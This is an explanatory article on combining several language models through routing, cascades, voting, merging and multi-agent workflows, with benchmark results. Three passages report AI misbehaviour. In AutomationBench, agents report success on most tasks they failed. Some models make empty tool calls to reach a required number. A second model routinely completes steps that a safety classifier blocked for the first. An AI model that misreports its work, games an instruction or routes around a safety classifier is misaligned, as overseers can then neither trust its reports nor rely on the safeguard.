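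In the final table, Lee assigned tasks to the cheaper model wherever the difference in accuracy was not consistent between the two runs. With this table, the models answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 with Opus 5. But Lee chose the models and scored the table on the same questions, with only 42 per type of task, so the table would probably do worse on new questions. Each type of task also came from a single dataset, so the table may reflect peculiarities of the seven datasets as much as differences between the types of task.

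In the data of Li and colleagues, task type accounts for much less of the gap. Choosing the best model for each dataset closes only 22% of the gap for the small models and 16% for the flagships, even though that choice also uses hindsight. One reason may be that models know different facts, and nothing in a question indicates which model knows the answer. On SimpleQA, where all the questions are of one type, short factual questions, the best flagship model answers 54.5% correctly and the oracle answers 85.1%. A table by task type should therefore work better when models differ in skills, such as coding or extracting data, than when they differ in which facts they know.

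To test routing under good conditions, Cakiroglu and colleagues moved successes between models in the recorded results so that a visible feature of each problem determined which model was the specialist. A router that looked at similar problems then recovered 7.9 points of a 14.6-point gap, or 54%. On the original pool of near-identical models, a router had to fail on fewer than 48% of the disagreement tasks to break even, and none of the routers they tested had a detectable gain.

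In real workloads, the visible feature can be as simple as the year in a search question, as in the questions Hu and colleagues studied. A router is most promising when the workload mixes several kinds of task and the best overall model is clearly weak on at least one kind that the router can recognise. If a company already knows which workflow each task belongs to, a table that assigns a model to each workflow may give it most of the benefit.

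### Testing a router before relying on it

The company should test a router on tasks that were not used to build it, and count only the tasks that the router sends to a model other than A. Suppose the router sends 25 of 100 new tasks to other models. They solve 12 tasks that A would have failed and fail 5 that A would have solved, while the other 8 come out the same either way. The net gain is seven percentage points, but 17 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5 about 14% of the time, so the company would need more tasks to be confident that the router helps.

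Trying many routers and keeping the best one also leads to the winner's curse. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) examines what gain a test can still certify after someone has tried many models and routers on it. A simpler precaution is to set aside a final batch of tasks and use it only once, to test the winning router.

A router can also fall back on A when its confidence is low. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues found that this reduced the losses from routing on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, where their router did worse than the best model, but made results worse on Omni-MATH, where the router was ahead. The thresholds for falling back also seemed to depend on the dataset, so a company should set them using its own tasks.

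## Choosing or merging after the models have answered

A router has to predict which model will succeed. If the models answer first, the system only has to check which ones succeeded, which is often easier. For example, it is hard to predict from a customer's message whether B would refund the right amount, but once B has finished, a short program can compare the refund in the ledger with the order.

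To beat the best single model, a verifier that chooses between the models' answers has to be right as often as a router, which sees only the text of the task. If the company runs both A and B on the 200 tasks, exactly one of them succeeds on 60: A on 35 and B on 25. To beat A alone, a verifier or a router has to choose correctly on more than 35 of those 60, or 58%.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) tested both situations. In one experiment, ten models tried to fix software issues from SWE-Bench. Success was hard to predict but easy to check, because the benchmark's own tests checked each fix. In the other, some models specialised in mathematics and others in programming. The router knew which benchmark each problem came from, so success was easy to predict, but answers were hard to check. The scores below are averages over budgets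 ranging from the cheapest model's cost to the most expensive one's.

| Method | Software issues | Mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of models at the same budget | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Router | 40.5 | 58.2 |
| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Cascade with a better stopping rule | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Cascade routing, which combines the two | 54.2 | 58.2 |

The router gained nothing on the software issues, and the cascades gained little on the other problems. A cascade is worth its extra runs only if success can be predicted much better from a finished answer than from the task alone. The cascades' gain on software issues is also optimistic, because the same tests checked and graded the fixes, so the check was never wrong.

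### Cascades and when to stop

The simplest stopping rule scores each answer and accepts it if the score exceeds a threshold, as FrugalGPT did with headlines. Because this rule depends only on the current answer, a low score triggers a call to the next model even on tasks where that model will almost certainly fail too.

A better rule compares stopping with continuing. Let q be the estimated chance that the answer in hand is right, q′ the chance that the system will return a right answer if it also runs the next model, c the cost of that model and v the value of a success. Running the next model pays if

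v × (q′ − q) > c.

Money already spent does not matter when deciding whether to run another model. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, the system first expects one model to succeed 50% of the time and a second model 80%. The first model then gives a long answer with only 30% confidence. This suggests that the task is hard, so the system lowers its estimates to 30% and 60%. Running the second model would therefore raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points. If it costs $2, running it pays only if a success is worth more than $2/0.3, or about $6.70.

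The full rule also accounts for models after the next one, because a strong third model can justify continuing past a weak second one. It also accounts for the chance that a usually weaker model gives the better answer, so the models in a cascade need not differ in size. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that a threshold works as well as the full rule only under narrow conditions, mainly that the estimates for the later models are the same for every task.

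The threshold did worst where the check was perfect, because a test only passes or fails. A threshold can then either accept every answer or accept only those that pass. The first setting always stops at the cheapest model, and the second runs all ten models on any issue that none of them can fix, so neither makes good use of a medium budget.

Cascade routing also lets the system skip models or change their order:

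1. Estimate each model's quality and cost on the task.
2. List every set of models that includes the ones already run. For each set, estimate the quality of its best answer and its total cost.
3. Find the set with the best balance of quality and cost.
4. If that set contains models that have not run yet, run the cheapest of them, update the estimates and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

With eleven models there are up to 2,048 sets, but the system can discard most of them. If adding a model to a set makes the balance worse, the system also rules out every larger set that contains all of those models.

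The benefit of cascade routing depends on the quality of the estimates. Dekoninck and colleagues simulated good and bad estimators by adding random noise to the true results of ROUTERBENCH's eleven models. With little noise, cascade routing scored 87.3, compared with 84.3 for a threshold cascade and 83.3 for a router. With a lot of noise, cascade routing scored 74.2, the router 72.5 and the threshold cascade 69.7, which was below the 70.5 scored by a random mix of models. On multiple-choice and reasoning questions, with an estimator that a company could build, cascade routing beat the best alternative by at most about one point.

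That estimator relied on the probabilities the models assigned to their own tokens. These probabilities can mislead, because a model that has misunderstood a task can assign high probability to every token of a fluent but wrong answer. Many commercial services also do not reveal them.

A company can instead run the model several times and see whether its answers agree. Josef Chen built a cascade in which GPT-5-nano answered each question five times and Claude Opus 4.8 took over when the answers disagreed. A randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. On questions not used to set the agreement threshold, the cascade was 11 points more accurate than a random mix of the two models at the same cost. When Chen added noise until agreement was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, the advantage shrank to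 about one point.

Agreement among a model's answers cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Such mistakes seem to be common when models judge people's work. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that repeated samples from one model contained almost the same errors. A cascade that relies on agreement will therefore tend to accept a model's most consistent mistakes.

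### Retrying or switching after a failure

When the check rejects an answer, the system can run the same model again or switch to another. *Resample or Reroute?* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) compared these options on 152 short programming problems. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, each wrote ten programs per problem. A basic set of tests served as the check, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed a second, hidden set.

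The smaller model failed the basic tests in 294 of its 1,520 runs. After such a failure, another run of the same model would have given a correct program 22% of the time, and a run of the larger model 37% of the time. Across all 1,520 runs, switching to the larger model after a failure raises the share of correct programs by 2.9 percentage points more than retrying the smaller one does (95% interval 0.9 to 5.2).

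The two models were almost equally accurate overall, with the larger correct in 68.6% of its runs and the smaller in 68.4%. Switching helped because a model's failure on a task is stronger evidence that the task is hard for that model than for another. Even two models from the same family differed enough for switching to help.

In a second comparison, Chen tested whether a system could decide case by case between switching models and retrying. Each attempt started with the larger model and then allowed one more run, whether or not the tests had rejected the first program. Always switching to the smaller model gave a correct program in 1,167 of 1,520 attempts, and always retrying the larger one did so in 1,153. Chen trained two selectors on features of the first program, such as its length and structure, and neither beat always switching. Choosing the better option each time in hindsight would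 have succeeded in 1,208 attempts, 41 more than always switching. That gap is not evidence that a selector could do better, because hindsight would gain about 48 by luck alone if the two options were equally good on every problem.

Retrying and switching were also about equally good on BigCodeBench, a harder set of problems, when the first program was wrong but had passed the visible tests. Of 221 such programs, a retry would have fixed 31 and a switch would have fixed 32, but 167 would have stayed wrong either way. Chen had decided in advance how many cases a selector would need to learn from, and stopped when there were too few. The paper first appeared in July 2026 with broader claims about learned policies, which Chen withdrew in September.

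A fixed rule is therefore a sensible default, and this evidence favors switching to B when A fails. The evidence covers only two small models writing short programs, but a company can cheaply repeat the comparison by running A and B again on the tasks that A failed.

### Running several models and testing a shortlist

If a check is slow or needs a person's time, the company can collect answers from several models and check only a shortlist. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) compares ways of choosing the shortlist. Ten coding models, with about 7 to 16 billion parameters, each wrote ten patches for each of 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. A rule then selected ten of the 100 patches per bug, and the bug counted as repaired if any of the ten passed the project's tests.

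The best single model repaired 112 bugs with its own ten patches. At least one of the ten models repaired 205.

| How the shortlist of ten is chosen | Bugs repaired | Share of the 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity: patches most similar to all the others | 22–25 | 11–12% |
| First patch from each model | 97 | 47% |
| All ten patches from the best model | 112 | 55% |
| Patches least similar to the others | 125–129 | 61–63% |
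| Diversity: patches with widely spread scores | 152–167 | 74–81% |

The diversity rule gives each patch a score, such as its similarity to the other patches or the models' confidence in it. It starts the list with the highest- and lowest-scoring patches, then repeatedly adds the patch whose score is furthest from those already listed. Using a standard code metric to measure similarity, it repaired 164 bugs, or 80% of the union.

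Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the failure of the first rule a "popularity trap". Models often write nearly the same wrong patch, and these near-copies fill the shortlist. The result makes the popular patch seem wrong more often than it is, because testing ten near-copies is also a poor use of ten tests. A shortlist of one popular patch and nine different ones would probably have done much better.

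Diversity helps only because the company can use tests to choose among the ten different patches. The benefit also varies. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, the best model solved 155 problems, and at least one model solved 185. Taking the first solution from each model solved 169, while the diversity rule solved between 158 and 170, depending on which score it used.

The way patches are shortlisted matters in small pools too. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also tried all 45 pairs of models on Defects4J. When the shortlist contained the first few patches from each model, 17 pairs repaired fewer bugs than their better member did alone. With the diversity rule, every pair repaired more. These are small models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to leading ones.

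Where no tests exist, another model can compare the answers. The company should first measure how often this judge picks correctly on graded tasks where only one answer is right, since in the example with A and B it needs to do so more than 58% of the time. Asking the same judge three times and taking the majority probably won't help much, since the improvement was close to zero when Li and Hai tried it. A judge may make the same mistakes as the models it judges, so a judge from outside the pool is worth trying.

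### Voting

In the 200-task example, a strict majority vote did worse than A alone because it rejected every correct answer that only one model found. Josef Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 current models. On an easy mix of questions, the majority vote was on average 2 points less accurate than the group's best member. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set, it was 10 points less accurate, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

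Models of equal quality avoid that problem, but shared errors still limit how accurate a vote can be. Li and Hai measured these errors with 28 models that approved or rejected claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. The 1,557 items had known labels, and each model judged every item four times, giving 174,384 votes.

In their theory, each voter has a hidden score for an item, which is partly common to all voters and partly its own. A voter errs when its score crosses a cut-off. More voters average out the individual parts but leave the common part unchanged. If each voter is right with probability p, and the hidden scores have a correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

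Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 0 if ρ is 0. Open-weight models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6, which gives a limit of about 14%, compared with 20% for one voter. Repeated samples from the same model had a median ρ of 1.00, so they act almost as a single voter.

A majority is also not always the right threshold. If five models review refund requests, the company can approve a request when one, three or all five of them agree. The best number k depends on the cost of each mistake, and the quantity to minimise is

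share of good requests rejected + κ × share of bad requests approved.

The weight κ compares the two kinds of mistake. Suppose 10% of requests are bad, a wrong approval costs $90 and a wrong rejection costs $10. Then κ = (0.1 × 90)/(0.9 × 10) = 1. If a wrong approval costs $360 instead, κ rises to 4 and the company should usually require more approvals.

Li and Hai chose k on half of the items and measured the loss on the other half. Choosing k by cost reduced the loss from 60.3 to 52.5 (lower is better), even though the calculation treated the errors as independent. Adding the measured correlations reduced it further, to 50.8. Taking the costs into account therefore produced about four fifths of the total 16% reduction. A company with enough graded cases may not need to model the correlations, because it can count both kinds of mistake directly for each k.

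Correlated errors can also make unanimity misleading. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the effect for nine voters that each err 20% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If something such as an outdated document misleads all of them in 10% of cases, and raises their error rate to 80% in those cases, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases overall. Adding voters could not bring this below 10%, because a larger group would be misled just as often.

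The company could then send some of the votes to a verifier. Krishnamaneni and Kurni assumed one that errs 2% of the time and can check about a quarter of the cases. Checking the closest votes reduces the error rate to 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for random checks. But if the bad document misleads each voter 90% of the time instead of 80%, checking the closest votes gives an error rate of 10.0%, worse than the 9.4% from random checks. Starting with the votes where checking has the largest expected benefit, in this case the unanimous ones, gives 6.7%.

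The order changes because all nine voters are wrong in 39% of the misleading cases (0.9⁹), but all nine are right in only 13% of the ordinary ones (0.8⁹). Almost a quarter of unanimous verdicts are then wrong. These calculations are for imaginary voters. A company can find out which situation it is in by grading a sample of unanimous, clear and close votes and comparing their error rates.

### Merging

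Voting works when answers fall into a few categories. When models write reports or emails, no two answers are the same, so a system can merge them instead.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known design, Mixture-of-Agents. Several models, called proposers, answer the request independently. Each model in the next layer receives all these answers, with a warning that some may be wrong, and writes an improved answer. After one or more such layers, a single model, called the aggregator, writes the final answer.

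This design, with six open models and three layers, scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then a leading model. The benchmark has 805 everyday instructions, and the score is how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the answers to GPT-4's own, adjusted for length. Merging the six answers also did much better than having the aggregator pick one. A two-layer version scored 61.3% with six different proposers and 56.7% with six samples from one model, which seemed to show that using different models helps.

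Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, found the opposite by sampling a better model. Their method, Self-MoA, merges six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the same six models, and scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture. The original figures already supported this result. The single model that scored 56.7% appears to be Qwen1.5-110B, which has exactly that score as a proposer in another comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues. WizardLM scored 63.8% in that comparison, more than the mixture's 61.3%.

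Li, Lin and colleagues also tested three small models, each best at one subject: general knowledge (MMLU), predicting what code does (CRUX) or mathematics (MATH). They compared 13 mixtures with six samples from the best model for each subject.

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the subject, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
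| Self-MoA, merged by the general-knowledge model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Self-MoA, merged by the best model for the subject | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the best model. As is typical when merging fails, the aggregator received right answers and replaced them with wrong ones. The losses came partly from the mixing and partly from the aggregator. All 13 mixtures used the general-knowledge model as the aggregator, and it lowered the mathematics score even when every answer it received came from the mathematics model. A company should therefore not use a cheap model to merge the work of better ones.

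To explain the results, Li, Lin and colleagues measured the quality of each group of answers by the proposers' average accuracy, and its diversity by how many effectively different answers it contained. Over about 70 combinations of models and settings per subject, they fitted the line

score = α × quality + β × diversity + γ,

with quality and diversity both measured in standard deviations (β has nothing to do with the all-wrong rate here). Both helped, but quality mattered more. The values of α and β were 2.6 and 1.8 for general knowledge, 4.5 and 1.4 for code, and 4.7 and 2.8 for mathematics. Adding a different model usually raises diversity and, unless the model is as good as the others, lowers quality.

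Mixing can therefore help when the models are about equally good. Li, Lin and colleagues merged 30 answers from one model on MMLU. Adding answers from an equally good model then raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding answers from a model 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5%. But in another test with the same two equally good models, combining three answers from each scored 70.7%, below the 71.3% for six answers from one of them.

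Mixing also did slightly better when the three subjects were unlabelled, with the best mixture scoring 60.0% compared with 59.7% for six samples from the model with the highest average. But choosing the best model for each subject and sampling it six times scored 62.7%, so knowing the type of task helped more than mixing.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Josef Chen selected six models whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 74% to 86.5% and compared groups of them with repeated samples from the best model. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated samples. With three answers each, the mixed group was more accurate than the repeated samples by 2.7 points on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 of Chen's divisions of the samples. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and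 not statistically significant.

### Searching with several models

The methods described so far combine finished answers once, whereas a search can use feedback on each attempt to decide what to try next. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) describes AB-MCTS, a search method from Sakana AI in which the attempts form a tree. At each point in the tree, the system either writes a new answer from scratch or refines an existing one, depending on how earlier attempts scored in an external check such as a set of tests. Older tree searches fix in advance how many new answers to try at each point. With several models, this kind of search can also choose which model makes the next attempt.

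Fang, Wei and Chen (2026), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds Through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration*, make that choice depend on what is wrong with the current answer. In their illustration, a task needs both medical knowledge and code to calculate a drug dose. One model gets the medicine right but makes a syntax error, so the system passes the draft to a model that is good at code. Each round has three steps:

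1. A review identifies the main fault in the current answer.
2. The system picks the model that it expects to be best at fixing this kind of fault. The prediction comes from results so far, with a bonus for models that it has tried less often.
3. The chosen model revises the answer, and the system checks whether the revision preserves or improves it.

Fang and colleagues tested this method on programming, mathematics, general knowledge and data visualisation. It beat repeated refinement by a single model on every benchmark with every pool they tried. Pools of mid-sized open models matched the average score of GPT-5.2, a leading model of late 2025, at a lower estimated cost.

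This result is more hopeful than Teng-Ruei Chen's, whose selectors failed to identify when to switch. This system's diagnosis of what went wrong may be a more useful signal than the surface features of a program, which were all that those selectors used. But the search needs reliable feedback in every round, because later rounds build on the mistake if the review misses the fault or the check accepts a worse revision.

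### Matching the method to the check

How easily the company can check a result largely decides which method to try first:

| What the company can check | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Every result, quickly and reliably | A cascade that switches models after a failure, or a search if failures give useful feedback |
| A few results per task, because checks are slow or expensive | Several models and a varied shortlist for the check |
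| No results, but the answers fall into a few categories | A vote among models of similar accuracy, with a threshold based on the cost of each mistake |
| No results, and the answers are free text | Several answers from the best model, merged by a model at least as good |

One workflow may need more than one row. In the refund task, for example, the amount is easy to check, but the message to the customer is free text. For each step, the chosen method should beat both A alone and repeated runs of A on new graded tasks. If it does not, A should do that step alone.

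## Building several models into a workflow agent

Cascades, votes and merges are designed for tasks that every model can start afresh. A maths question stays the same however many models attempt it, and a programmer can throw away a bad patch. A workflow agent changes records and sends messages as it works, so a second model may start from a different situation than the first did.

### What changes in a long job

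Suppose a customer, Harlow, disputes an invoice for 12 software seats at $200 each because its contract covers only 10. The complaint is in the inbox, the contract is in the customer records, and a chat thread shows that Harlow agreed in March to add an eleventh seat. The right credit is therefore $200, not the $400 Harlow requested. The agent has to issue the credit, reply to Harlow and post a note for the finance team.

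An agent that misses the chat thread will credit $400 and send Harlow a confirmation email that can't be taken back. If a second model then starts from the original request, it may issue another $200, or it may find the existing credit and treat the dispute as over.

Some accounting systems guard against duplicates with idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The agent attaches a unique key to each request, and if the same key arrives twice, the system returns the first result without creating a second credit. APIs.io, a directory of programming interfaces, reports in *Automation lets agents sign in, and 8.8 percent of it documents how* (2026) that only 8.8% of 1,448 automation providers document this protection, although others may offer it without saying so. The key also stops only repeats of the same request. It doesn't stop the second model from issuing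 a $200 credit after the first has issued $400, because that is a new request with a new key.

Separating deciding from acting is safer. The agent reads the real records but only lists the changes it intends to make, and other software makes them after a check. Until then, the company can discard the list and have another model start again. This works for the credit and the email, but not for jobs in which the agent must act and wait for a reply before deciding what to do next.

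A model that takes over partway through a job also needs the request, the actions so far and their results. Any handover can lose some of this information. If each one loses an essential fact 3% of the time, a job with five handovers loses at least one about 14% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵).

### AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on work much like the Harlow dispute. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells workflow automation. Zapier first built the benchmark to choose models for its own products (Clifton, 2026, *Introducing AutomationBench*).

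The benchmark simulates 47 business applications, including inboxes, customer records, spreadsheets and chat. The agent receives one instruction and cannot ask questions. It has one tool to search the descriptions of about 500 operations and another to carry them out. The benchmark has 600 public tasks, and the official scores come from a separate private set.

In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The records contain three companies with similar names, and two spreadsheets contain outdated rows. The agent must find the email that explains which team to notify. It must also find an urgent support case under Meridian's parent company, because that case means a second team needs to know.

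A program grades only the final state of the applications. For the Meridian task, the agent must pass six checks, three of which confirm that the wrong teams received no email. The agent's own report does not affect the grade and would be unreliable, since Claude Opus 4.7 declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. A cascade that called a second model only when the first reported failure would have missed most of these failures.

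In April 2026, Opus 4.7 came first, passing 9.9% of the tasks, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 9.6% and GPT-5.4 with 7.6%. Shepard and Salimans also report that Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus passed, and that the two models' successes had a Jaccard overlap of 0.17. At least one of the two models therefore passed about 16.6% of the tasks, 6.7 points more than Opus alone.

Luck could explain an overlap that low, as it could for the leading pair on KWBench, even though total scores typically varied by less than one point between runs. For example, a model with a 29% chance of passing each of a third of the tasks, and no chance of passing the rest, would also pass about 10% overall, and two of its runs would overlap by 17%.

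By early December 2026, the top score had risen to 56.3%, according to Zapier. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) attributes that score to Gemini 4 Neon. The benchmark has been revised several times since April, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable, but the revisions are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

Calculating the union coverage of the current models requires their results on each task, because their scores give only a range. In human resources, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra passes 43.3% of the tasks and Gemini 4 Argon passes 39.2%, so together they could cover anywhere from 43.3% to 82.5%.

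Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the private set of 657 tasks and gives partial credit. In *AutomationBench-AA*, the leader, Neon, achieves 94% of the objectives, or 79.3% after a deduction for broken business rules. The tasks average about 18 checks each. An agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each of 18 checks would pass all of them only 58% of the time. Many of Neon's failures may therefore be due to one or two missed details, and finding those details could be cheaper than having another model redo the task.

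### One model for the whole job

The simplest way to use several models is to choose one when Harlow's email arrives and let it finish the task. That model receives the original email and nothing from any other model, so no information can be lost in a handover. But the router has to choose based on the email, and nothing in it indicates that a chat thread will matter.

If the agent credits $400, the log records one model's actions from start to finish, so an investigator can see that the model never opened the chat thread. To find out whether another model would have opened it, the company has to rerun the job on a saved copy of the original records.

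Zapier publishes the best score in each business domain, which shows how much an agent could gain from a simple table that assigns one model to each domain. The leaderboard gives percentages, and the number of tasks in each domain can be calculated from these and the total of 657 tasks.

| Domain | Tasks | Best model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 117 | Gemini 4 Neon | 69 |
| Marketing | 100 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68 |
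| Operations | 100 | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68 |
| Support | 100 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46 |
| Finance | 120 | Gemini 4 Neon | 78 |
| Human resources | 120 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 52 |
| Total | 657 | | 381 |

The top entry passes 370 tasks with one model at one setting, so choosing the best model for each domain would add 11 tasks, or 1.7 percentage points. Even this overstates the gain, because the best model and reasoning setting for each domain were chosen after the results were known. A company that mostly automates human resources work might still prefer Astra, which passes five more of those tasks than the runner-up.

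Such a table can go out of date within months. Artificial Analysis announced its version in July 2026, in *Announcing AutomationBench-AA*. Finance was then the hardest domain, with agents completing about a third of the objectives, compared with about 60% in support and operations. On Zapier's stricter measure, the best model now passes 65% of finance tasks but only 46% of support tasks.

The company could also give the whole job to a second model if the first one fails. But AutomationBench starts every model with a fresh copy of the simulated business, so the union coverage, even if Zapier published it, would only describe second attempts from a clean start. A real company can give the second model a clean start only if it can postpone or undo the first model's changes.

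### A different model for some steps

A harness can also switch models during the job. For the Harlow dispute, a cheap model might read the inbox and the contract, a stronger one might decide on the credit, and a third might write the reply. The harness passes each new model either the whole history or a summary.

If the second model gets the whole history, it can read the chat thread, provided the first model opened it. It usually cannot read the first model's private reasoning, which many commercial services withhold. The history might show that the first model chose one of two accounts named Harlow, but not why.

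A summary can lose more information. If it contains only the facts that Harlow's contract covers 10 seats and the invoice is for 12, the second model will credit $400, because nothing it received suggests that a fact is missing.

The log then shows the wrong credit under the second model's name, although the first model made the mistake when it wrote the summary. To trace the mistake, the company has to record which model took each step and the exact text that model received.

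Results on AutomationBench show that one model can take over from another in the middle of many tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 has a safety classifier, a separate program that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. When the classifier stops a step, Claude Opus 5 completes that step and Fable then finishes the task. Opus 5 stepped in on 260 of the 657 tasks, about 40%, and the pair passed 31.4%. The score does not show whether the pair is better than Opus 5 alone.

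In July, Artificial Analysis tested an earlier pair and its fallback model separately. Claude Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 18% of tasks, scored 48.6%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 48.5%. The fallback let Fable keep working after a refusal, but the pair was hardly better than Opus 4.8 alone. Fallbacks have since become routine. Zapier ran Claude Fable 5.2 with fallbacks enabled on every request, so a score listed under one model's name may come from two.

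In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) show how differently models work on the same job. They first published the study in June and have since added newer models. It covers about 154,000 trajectories (complete records of runs) from 38 models on four coding benchmarks. All the models used one harness, with small adjustments for each model family.

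Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same pass rate on SWE-bench Verified but worked differently. Opus started writing its own small tests early, made most of its edits in the middle of a run, and spent much of the end running the repository's existing tests. Gemini relied on its own small tests for almost the whole run and used the existing tests only near the end.

Gemini also undid more of its own progress than Opus. Gupta and colleagues measured how much of a known correct fix was still missing at each point in a run. If 20% was missing and the agent's next edit raised this to 60%, it had backtracked by 40 points. Gemini's average backtracking peaked at 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 for Opus.

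Models also differ in when they make progress. On Deep-SWE, which requires larger repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 had equal pass rates, but Sol typically had half the fix in place 41% of the way through a run, and Grok only after 69%. A harness that replaced any model without visible progress by the halfway point would often interrupt Grok shortly before it started to succeed.

Models with these different working styles may still solve the same tasks, because they can reach the same fix in different ways. But the differences make it harder to switch between models. An instruction to make at least 50 tool calls helped Claude models, while Gemini and Grok often made empty calls to reach the number. Line numbers helped most models read files but caused problems for Grok. A harness that switches models between steps has to adapt its prompts and tools to each model, or some of them will do worse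 than they would alone.

### Fixed roles

Other systems give each model a permanent role. In the Harlow dispute, a planner decides what to do and sends orders to a worker, which looks up records, makes changes and reports back. A reviewer checks the proposed credit.

The planner never receives what the worker leaves out of those reports. Suppose the planner requests the number of seats in Harlow's contract. The worker finds a mention of the March chat in the account notes but reports only "10 seats", because that answers the request. The planner then orders a $400 credit. A reviewer given only the contract and the order will approve it, but one with access to search the records may find the eleventh seat.

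*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) measured how a team of three agents fails in customer service. One agent planned and talked to a simulated customer, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. In each conversation, all three ran on the same model. The study covered six models and about 7,950 conversations in airline, retail and telecom support.

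The team scored an average of 28 points lower than a single agent (95% interval 12 to 44), although it was allowed four times the tokens of a fairly long single-agent conversation. It did worse in 12 of the 13 model-domain combinations that passed basic technical checks and tied in the other. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The logs show part of the reason. Only the database agent could see the tool descriptions, and it carried out just 25% of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist, 19% used the wrong names for the tool's inputs, and 41% were refused or sent back. Many conversations ended because the team ran out of tokens or never made a change the task required. The team did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database.

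Part of the 28-point loss may therefore come from a fault that a better design could fix. In a small trial, Yang and Shi showed the planner the tool descriptions, and the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written. They did not repeat the main experiment with this correction.

An earlier comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), found that how much a team of agents helps depends heavily on the task. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, and gave single agents and teams the same average budget of reasoning tokens. Except in a small side experiment, all agents in a team ran on the same model. The table shows average pass rates for a single agent and for the best of four team designs.

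| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Common business activities | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| Software issues | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |

Picking the best of four designs in hindsight makes the teams look somewhat better than a company should expect, but the gain in financial analysis is still too large to dismiss. In that task, separate agents could study news, regulatory filings and business operations at the same time, and a lead agent combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and the team spent its budget discussing a recipe that a single agent looked up and followed in three turns. In the Harlow dispute, three agents could search the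 inbox, records and chat in parallel, but the decision about the credit depends on all three results.

Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule is weak because it comes from only six benchmarks, and the evidence for it weakens when the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark. In two of Yang and Shi's combinations, the single agent succeeded clearly less than 45% of the time, but the team still scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

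The planner-led design also did poorly with mixed models. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Teams with a lead agent did 12.6 points worse on average than teams using only the stronger model. Teams whose members debated as equals did 2.0 points better, mostly because of the stronger model. In further tests with strong and weak models from the same company, teams with a lead agent did better when the strong model was the worker than when it was the lead. A company that can afford the strong model in only one role should therefore try it first as the worker.

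Giving agents separate roles can help when it stops one agent's assumptions from influencing another's. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent that fixes a bug from the agent that tests the fix, because a single agent may write a weak test and then a fix that satisfies only that test. The fixing agent sees whether the tests passed and which code statements may have caused a failure, but not the tests themselves. If the bug report is vague, a third agent explores the code first.

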